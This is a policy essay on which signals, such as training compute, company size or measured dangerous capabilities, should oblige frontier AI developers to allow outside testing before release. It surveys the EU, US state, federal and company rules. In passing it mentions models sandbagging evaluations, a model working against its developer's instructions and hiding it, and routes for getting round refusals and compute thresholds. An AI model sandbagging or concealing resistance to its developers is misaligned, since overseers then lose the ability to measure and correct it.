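# Early warning indicators for frontier AI: which capability signals should trigger evaluation before release

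## What a trigger is and how governments learn what a model can do

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability developers have reached. A model that is good at writing software may also help someone break into a computer network, and one that is good at biology may help someone make a weapon. Developers usually do not seek these abilities and often discover them only by testing. Pre-release evaluation means testing a finished or nearly finished model before outsiders can use it. Companies do most of this testing themselves, but since 2024 the American and British governments have also done some, on terms the companies agreed to.

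A trigger is a fact about a new model, or about the company that trained it, that obliges the company to let others test the model before release. A trigger that is too narrow lets a dangerous model be released untested, while one that is too broad occupies the few skilled testers with harmless models. Someone must also be able to establish the fact before the release date.

### Indicators, thresholds and triggers

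Four terms recur in this debate, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose the worry is that a model could break into a company's network by itself, and testers have built a practice network in which a complete break-in takes 20 steps.

An *indicator* is an observable fact suggesting that a dangerous capability is present or near. Examples are the new model completing 12 steps where its predecessor completed 5, or an unexpected jump in its general programming ability. Indicators are evidence, some of it weak, and do not by themselves require anyone to act.

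The *capability threshold* is the stated level of ability at which a model needs safeguards or review, which in this example is completing all 20 steps without human help. The *alert threshold* is lower, so that reaching it leaves time to act. How much lower depends partly on how fast scores can rise. If they can rise by four steps between one round of testing and the next, an alert threshold of 18 is too high, because a model could score 17 in one round and its successor could reach 20 before the next. The alert threshold must be 16 or below, and lower still if safeguards take months to build.

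A *trigger* is the condition that puts a legal or agreed duty into effect. A law might say that any developer whose model completes 16 steps must give a government tester access before release. A legislature could instead base the duty on the amount of computation used in training, without mentioning networks. According to Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment of services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, which has little to do with hacking or biology.

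Companies already set their own thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without added protections could pose a severe risk. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which indicate that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. Google DeepMind (2024), the company's AI laboratory, had already described the same aim of testing often enough to get advance warning.

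*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, surveys twelve company policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The most common dangers they cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to build better ones. The thresholds tend to be worded broadly. One in the policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. Under these policies, the company decides what test score counts as significant help. The California law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them set the levels.

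### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do rather than how it usually behaves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes how leading developers run these evaluations. Before testing the model, specialists outline how an attack might unfold and ask which steps now stop most people who would try it. For a biological weapon, one such step might be laboratory work that requires hands-on skill.

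Testers then assemble tasks relevant to those steps. These can be exam questions on virology, hacking exercises in which the model must recover hidden text, or a whole practice network like the one above.

The next step is elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full ability. Models for public use are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so some developers keep a version with few refusals for testing. Testers give the model tools, try different prompts, allow it more computing time and sometimes train it further on the task. How far they go depends on who they think might misuse the model. An amateur will use ordinary tools and well-known tricks for getting round refusals, but a better-resourced attacker who obtained the model might remove its safety training altogether.

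Software or experts can score the tests. A model's answers vary between runs, so testers repeat the tasks. They also check that the training data did not include the test questions and that the model is not deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). Giving partial credit for completed steps can provide earlier warning than pass-or-fail scoring.

Evaluators then need to compare the score with a baseline. The easiest baseline is an older model that the developer already considers safe; this comparison takes days and is mostly automatic. A comparison with human experts is more informative. If a novice with the model still does far worse than a trained virologist on the key tasks, the bottleneck probably remains. The Forum estimates that this kind of assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. The most direct method is a trial in which some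 novices attempt a task with the model and others with only ordinary resources such as internet search. The difference between the groups is the model's *uplift*. These trials are too expensive to run on every model. They are also biased, because the organisers give participants a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find.

Results also become outdated as researchers find better ways to prompt a model. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform much better. A low score therefore shows only that the testers did not find a capability with the methods they used, while a high score on a sound test shows that the model has it.

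### Capability and risk

Risk depends on more than capability, so even a perfect measurement of what a model can do would not measure its risk. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensity to do harm, and note that the outcome also depends on the world around it, including how resilient society is. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it goes wrong by itself. Whether to release such a model then depends on whether its safeguards are adequate.

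Google similarly distinguishes inherent risk, before protections, from residual risk, after them. It may release a model above a critical level if it judges the residual risk acceptable. One factor it weighs is what other public models can already do. If a rival's equally capable model has few protections, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little danger. The risk of releasing a model can therefore go from unacceptable to acceptable from one month to the next without any change to the model.

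Access matters as much. In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 had different safeguards and a narrower set of users. Anthropic released a successor in the same way in September, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). The two models in each pair have the same underlying capability, but they differ in what a malicious stranger can do with them. When a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it loses control over both safeguards and access and cannot undo the release. Defence also matters, because an attacker can do less with a model once software makers have repaired the flaws it can find.

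Testers can measure a model's capability, though imperfectly. Assessing risk requires judgments about safeguards, attackers and defenders, which take longer and which reasonable people will dispute. It therefore makes sense to use capability, or a proxy for it, to trigger the evaluation, and to base later decisions on risk.

### How a government finds out

The fullest information comes from the developer. Shevlane and colleagues argue that nothing can replace a company's internal testing, because its staff know the model's design and have deeper access than outsiders. Developers can publish very detailed reports, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which runs to more than 240 pages. But the developer chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides when to publish. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of that model on 24 February 2026,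 six weeks before the report appeared on 7 April.

A government can also run its own tests. In the US, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work and publishes some of its findings, including an evaluation of the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Official testers can ask questions that a company would rather not ask, but under a voluntary scheme they see a model before release only if its developer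 lets them.

Independent evaluators are dependent in the same way. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release in 2023. Such evaluators can check what a company says about itself without being part of the state, but they often work through a limited interface. Shevlane and colleagues described the field at that time as under-developed.

Whistleblowers can fill some of the gaps. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists legal protection for whistleblowers, disclosure rules and monitoring as ways to let regulators see what developers are doing. An employee may reveal a test result the company left out, or a model it uses internally and never announced. Regulators can't rely on such disclosures, and one person's account may be incomplete or mistaken.

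The remaining channels mostly provide information after release. An incident, such as a real break-in by someone using the model, is strong evidence that a capability matters outside the laboratory, and it can expose a danger that no tester had thought of. But testing is meant to prevent such incidents. A few months without reported incidents prove little, since attackers do not announce their methods.

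Public benchmarks are standard tests that many groups can run. They are cheap, and they can be used on models from developers that have signed no agreement with anyone. They are good for following trends across generations of models. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that benchmarks connect only indirectly to real harm, that different laboratories run them differently, and that they no longer distinguish the best models once those models all score near the maximum. Outsiders without special access cannot run them on a new model before its release.

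### From the 2023 proposals to the 2026 agreements

Two papers in 2023 shaped the debate. In May, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research centres proposed that developers test for extreme risks throughout a model's development, and that governments require outside audits of highly capable models. In July, Anderljung and colleagues outlined a regulatory system with a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what is under development, and enforcement, possibly through licences.

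They had difficulty defining a trigger because many of the duties had to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. So they defined frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, and suggested a very large amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as a first filter. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation.

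President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters against theft, and the results of tests in which staff attack the model as an adversary would. Developers did not have to hand over a model or wait for permission.

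Both countries were also setting up institutes that could do the testing. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and it had begun testing models before deployment by February 2024. The American institute launched that same month, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The two soon agreed to test advanced models jointly, as the UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* explains. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI promised the American institute access to major new models before and after release, under memorandums described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memorandums are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

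President Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His administration later renamed the American institute CAISI. The reporting duty ended, but voluntary testing continued and spread. In Britain, Google DeepMind agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models in the *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* from DSIT, the British technology ministry. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Microsoft made a similar agreement with UK AISI the same day. CAISI had by then renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements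 With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

A decision by Anthropic a month earlier had made the question urgent. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, the company said it did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, it gave access to a group of large technology firms and other organisations for defensive work. No law required this restraint, and Anthropic states in a footnote to its report on the model that its own safety policy did not require it either. Another American developer with the same model could have put it on general sale without first letting any government test it.

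The model's debut "upended the White House's calculus on AI", according to CIO Dive, and in June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created another voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The order disclaims any power to impose mandatory licensing, and NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) adds that any regulation would have to come from Congress.

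People disagree about whether there should be a binding rule and what it should say. Some would base the rule on training compute and company size, which officials can check before anyone has tested the model. Others would base it on measured dangerous capabilities, so that only models with worrying test results face outside review. A third group would require testing of every new frontier model before release, whatever the developer's own results show. A fourth would keep testing before release voluntary.

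## The case for triggering on training compute and company size

Most supporters of a compute trigger admit that the number of operations used in training is a poor measure of danger. They would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely, because better measures are available too late or are too expensive to serve as the first check.

Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulating models by their abilities would be more direct, but people often learn what those abilities are only after training, and sometimes only after release. Compute is known earlier, because a developer has to secure the chips before training starts. The EU's AI Act relies on the same fact. Its *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance.

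Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of triggering on compute. They start from "scaling laws", the observation that a model's prediction errors shrink as its developer uses more compute for training. Smaller errors tend to bring greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A company could tune a model to score just under a benchmark limit and lose little, but if it cut compute without changing its methods, it would get a worse model. The cloud provider that rents out the chips can also confirm how much compute the developer used without seeing its code or data.

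Finally, a high threshold exempts small developers because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and about $70 million at 10^26. Belfield expected such rules to affect only a few companies, each once or twice a year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* bases its defence of thresholds on this point, calling them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation.

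### How to count training compute

For a language model, a common rule of thumb gives the training compute C, in floating-point operations (FLOP), as

C = 6 × N × D

Here D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token, which in many large models is only some of the total. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. About two are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

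Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C = 6 × (2×10^11) × (1.5×10^13) = 1.8×10^25 FLOP

That is nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a fifth of the 10^26 that American laws use.

An inspector can check the answer against the hardware. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9×10^20 operations, so the example needs about 95,000 chip-weeks, or 9,500 chips for ten weeks. Real training runs don't keep chips fully busy, and at 40 per cent of full speed the company would need about 24,000 chips for the same ten weeks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report both estimates, since a large gap between them may point to a false declaration. It also recommends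 investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute.

Which stages of training to count is less settled. After the first large run (pre-training), developers train a model further (post-training), for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because the later stages usually added only about 1 per cent. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek put roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 into post-training. The 2025 study, which Heim co-wrote, recommends counting by default all computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. This choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. If pre-training takes 9×10^24 FLOP and the later stages make up 20 per cent of the total, the total is about 1.1×10^25, and the model crosses the EU threshold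 only if the later stages are counted.

### The thresholds in law and in current proposals

The EU applies its heaviest duties to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but must prove it.

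The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, which Prighter reproduces as *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

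Three US states have enacted frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026): California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They then use revenue to identify "large" developers, which have further duties. KPMG notes that these duties mainly concern publishing safety plans, and that Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

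The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is still a bill. Its July text also sets its compute threshold at 10^26, and it expressly counts compute from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification toward the total for the original run. It has two company tiers, measured over the previous 36 months and across affiliated companies. In June, Anthropic (2026) instead proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* a lower compute threshold combined with a revenue or spending test that every covered developer must meet.

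| Rule | Training compute | Company size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | No test | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | "Large" developers: over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue test for "large" developers | Enacted late 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
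| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Revenue test for "large" developers | Enacted mid-2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Over 10^26, including later fine-tuning | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Bill |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Proposal |

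EU rules presumptively cover the model in the worked example, whoever made it. The three state laws and the federal bill do not cover it. Anthropic's proposal would cover it if Google had trained it, but not if a start-up had.

### Why the thresholds go out of date

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that developers of frontier models have doubled their training compute about every six months, so a fixed threshold catches more models every year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the coming months. He reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one, and the July text still has 10^25. When the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined SB 53, outside analysts put only a few models above the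 American threshold of 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. But compute that doubles every six months grows tenfold in about 20 months, so about as many models should soon pass 10^26 as pass 10^25 now.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Suppose they cut it to a third each year. An ability that takes 1.8×10^26 FLOP today would take 6×10^25 next year, which is under the American threshold, and 2×10^25 the year after. So the same threshold can be too low, because it covers last year's ordinary models, and too high, because it misses a model that is just as capable as one it covered before but was trained with less compute.

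Erben and colleagues note that regulators have not settled what the threshold is for, which determines how it should move. It should rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to learn what is coming, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability. They choose the first aim and would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

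This claim is much narrower than the one about risk, and easier to defend. Leading companies have tended to spend their efficiency gains on larger models, so their best models should stay near the top of any ranking by compute. The claim fails for capable models from developers with less compute. DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold in 2025, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, but CAISI's tests indicated that they were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

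### Capability that training compute misses

Modern models often do better when they have more computing time to work through a problem before answering, but the training count doesn't include that computing. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of the existing rules, found that all of them base their duties on training compute and none on inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. A developer could therefore train a model to just under the threshold and make up some of the difference by letting it think longer. The survey cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists this among four ways to reach frontier capability below a compute threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model already trained.

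Training compute also doesn't reflect the tools a model can use. If a company connects a model to a web browser and hacking software, or sets several copies to work on one target, the model may get through many more steps of a network attack with no change in its training compute.

Distillation means training a new model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of a stronger one. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the compute count for a distilled model includes the compute used for the original. This works when a company distils its own model, since it knows both figures. The rule is much harder to apply to a rival that has collected millions of answers through a public interface, because the rival doesn't know how much compute went into the original and has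 a strong incentive not to disclose where its data came from.

Fine-tuning by other companies may be the wider gap in Europe. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold is 6×10^24 FLOP for the model in the worked example, so a company could use 5×10^24 FLOP to make it better at hacking without taking on those duties. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The one-third rule is meant to spare the thousands of firms that adapt models for harmless purposes, and any rule strict enough to cover the hacking example would probably cover many of them too.

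Developers could also hide the compute itself. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify that reported figures are accurate or that a company has disclosed all its large runs. New methods let developers spread training over many smaller sites, which weakens supporters' earlier argument that a frontier run needs an enormous data centre that is hard to conceal. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines how far these methods would help someone evade the rules. It recommends that governments register clusters of chips above a certain processing speed or memory, and use whistleblowers, chip tracking and forensic accounting. Registration would make the rules harder to evade, but would also add a second set of thresholds to keep up to date.

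Dean Ball, a policy writer and long-standing sceptic, thinks all this limits the usefulness of compute thresholds. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he accepts them as a first draft meant to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government, but rejects them for any regulation that imposes real costs on developers.

### The supporters' replies

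Heim and Koessler would agree with Ball about the burdensome rules. In their scheme, a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. Decisions about safeguards should wait for the test results. Other regulators already use crude measures this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

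This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold. Their developers lose some time and money, and in the EU they can contest the classification. It works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the second stage. Among the enacted laws in the table, the only remedy is the Commission's power to designate such models, which depends on somebody noticing the model. If the developer has told no one what it is building, that will often happen only after release.

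A second reply is that legislators can revise the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that any threshold must come with a mechanism for updating it, and most of the rules have one. The Commission must amend the EU threshold when technological developments require it. California's technology department must report every year from 2027 on whether the state's definitions still fit, and Anthropic also proposes an annual review. But Europe's experience so far suggests that a duty to update the threshold does not lead to timely updates.

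A stranger defect in the FRONTIER Act is that the July text lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Officials would review the thresholds at least every two years and would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. But if better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with 3×10^25 FLOP, Congress would have to pass a new act to lower the threshold.

The third reply is to regulate the company instead of the model. A company's research budget includes the reinforcement learning, failed experiments and distillation that a compute count for one model can miss. A company would also find it harder to keep a billion dollars of spending just under a limit than to trim one training run. A threshold based on company size protects small firms more reliably than one based on compute. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a well-funded start-up could already afford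 10^25 FLOP, and they cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) compares compute, revenue and spending as ways to decide whom to audit, and concludes that the choice matters less than being able to change it later.

How the law combines the revenue and spending tests does matter, though. Suppose a laboratory has raised several billion dollars, spends $2 billion a year on research and sells nothing. Anthropic's rule would cover it because either revenue or spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act would not count it as a large developer because the Act requires both. The state laws use revenue, so they would not count it as one either, unless a parent company's sales were included in the total. Such a company could plausibly build a frontier model before it had any customers, so spending seems the better test,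 or at least a necessary alternative to revenue.

None of the rules in the table is purely company-based. Those with a size test apply it only to developers that have already crossed a compute threshold, so a rich company with a dangerous model trained on little compute is still exempt. A purely company-based rule would drop the compute condition and cover every new leading model from any developer that spends above the limit, including models trained on little compute. It would still miss a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight model.

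### What a regulator cannot learn from compute

Two models can each take 1.8×10^25 FLOP to train and still pose different risks. Suppose one developer gave its model long practice on hacking exercises, while another removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, which hardly changes the number of tokens. The first model would probably be better at breaking into networks and the second probably worse at helping with a biological weapon, but an official who had only the compute figures could not tell them apart. Compute is an even less reliable guide to the risks of specialised models. Heim and Koessler accept that some models with little training compute could pose significant risks, and would leave these partly to other regulation.

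The figures also give little idea of when a dangerous ability will appear. Prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, but performance on a particular task can jump, or seem to, when a model becomes able to complete the last of several steps. Erben and colleagues found that compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any one of them, which makes it less useful to an official who needs to know about one kind of task, such as cyberattacks.

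Training compute is even less informative about the risk of losing control of a model. That risk depends partly on whether the model will work against its developer's instructions and hide it, and partly on what the company lets the model do, such as running experiments on its successor with little supervision. The company can change these permissions in an afternoon, without further training.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers first notify regulators three to four weeks before training begins, which would give a testing office time to assign staff and prepare equipment. They acknowledge that the information has limited value for assessing risk at that point, because there is no trained model to test.

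## The case for triggering on measured dangerous capabilities

Supporters of a capability trigger want the duty to evaluate a model before release to depend on what the trained model can do. They argue that a criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's network succeeds or fails partly because of the model's hacking ability, regardless of how many chips trained it or how rich its developer is. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, attribute the danger to many abilities having both good and bad uses. A model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins.

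Training compute is only loosely related to these abilities, since two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose different risks. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and compute a very imperfect one, because compute indicates risk only through capability.

If both premises are right, the duty to accept outside testing should depend on whether a model has the dangerous capability. Such a rule would cover a cheaply trained model that hacks well and exempt an expensive one that doesn't. It would also go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, because a break-in becomes less harmful only when defences improve, not when training becomes more efficient.

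The premises show that capability is more relevant than compute, but they leave open whether officials can learn a model's capability in time. Most of the practical objections concern this question.

### Why not trigger on risk itself?

If the rule should be as close to the harm as possible, it seems it should refer to risk directly, as rules in other industries do. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI equivalent might limit how much a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

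A risk threshold would let a government treat different dangers consistently. If officials set separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology, they may unknowingly accept far more risk in one field than in the other. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a finished model to sell, that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

The difficulty is in the estimates, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government decides that a new model may add at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a cyberattack costing more than $10 billion. If 200 groups would attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's yearly chance of success by about

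0.001 ÷ 200 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million.

Specialists must then judge what test score corresponds to that increase. They may also disagree about the number of groups. If that number could be anywhere from 20 to 2,000, the permitted increase ranges from 50 down to 0.5 in a million before anyone has tested the model.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push risk above that level, and then base decisions mainly on those capability thresholds. Companies still have to deal with uncertainty about risk, but they do so once, when they set the threshold, instead of a few days before each launch. Risk thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Companies can manipulate test scores too, but another tester with access to the model can repeat the test.

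The paper also criticises the capability thresholds companies had set by 2024. Companies had mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds too strict, for example when few malicious people would have access to the model.

### What regulators could borrow from company frameworks

Companies already base decisions on capability in their safety frameworks. The company defines a level of capability that would be dangerous without further protection and tests its models for it at intervals. Once a model reaches that threshold, the company must have specified safeguards in place before taking a risky step such as release. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies of this kind, according to Koessler and colleagues, and 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to define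 thresholds for intolerable risk.

A regulator has practical reasons to copy this structure. The leading developers already employ people who run such tests, so a legal duty to run them would add less work than a new procedure would. Developers would also know the consequences of a high score in advance and have less room to dispute them afterwards.

However, the regulator would have to change who is in charge. A company controls every step under its own framework and can rewrite the policy. A binding rule would take away at least some of that control. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public would bear most of the harm.

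The legal threshold should probably also be lower than the one in a company framework, where crossing it means that the model needs safeguards. A trigger for outside evaluation has a milder consequence and should come earlier, so it belongs at or near the alert threshold, which was 16 of the 20 steps in the practice network from the opening section.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that regulators had not yet used capability thresholds. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), introduced one for cybersecurity only.

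As a first step, the order gave the US Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order itself does not define the term, by a score or otherwise.

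The NSA's director then decides which models meet the threshold, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, CISA and other officials (Defense One, 2026). The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they are not required to.

The remaining steps are voluntary for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose those partners, who receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The public may therefore get the model more than 30 days after the government does.

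The last clause of this part of the order is the one that disclaims mandatory licensing, and it covers preclearance and permits as well.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for government access. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it. His adviser David Sacks welcomed the change to 30 days because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

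The same article quotes an objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, that developers who decline the programme can still be given the label. The NSA assigns the label using a benchmark that developers can't see or contest. Koopman is right about released models, which the agency can test like anyone else. His objection has less force before release, because the NSA can't run its benchmark on a model until someone gives it the model.

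Critics also doubt that the programme is voluntary. On 26 June, two weeks after the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model more widely only after the administration approved the wider launch in July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the earlier action against Anthropic works as a threat against every other developer. If so, fear of what officials might do gives companies a strong reason to take part, and that reason has little to do with the threshold.

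The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the scheme could still miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The order's wording does make the criteria narrow. The benchmark measures cyber capability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold.

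### The framework of August 2026

The order also required a written framework for the voluntary steps. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, an official said on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework on time but would not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official said that the administration had no intention of broadcasting everything that was unclassified.

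Most of what is public about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at White House meetings with companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* cites them as saying that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, during which the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

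One way this definition differs from a pure capability trigger is that "state of the art" is relative. Suppose the best model completes 18 of the 20 steps. Six months later, the best model completes all 20, and a rival's new model completes 18. The rival's model is as dangerous as the earlier one was, but it may no longer count as state of the art.

The other difference is the exclusion of open models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The argument for capability triggers does not support this exemption. An open-weight model that can break into a network is at least as dangerous as a closed one with the same ability, and nobody can undo its release if a later test goes badly. Exempting the most capable open models therefore leaves out the cases where testing before release matters most, though there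 may be good commercial or strategic reasons to spare open developers a review.

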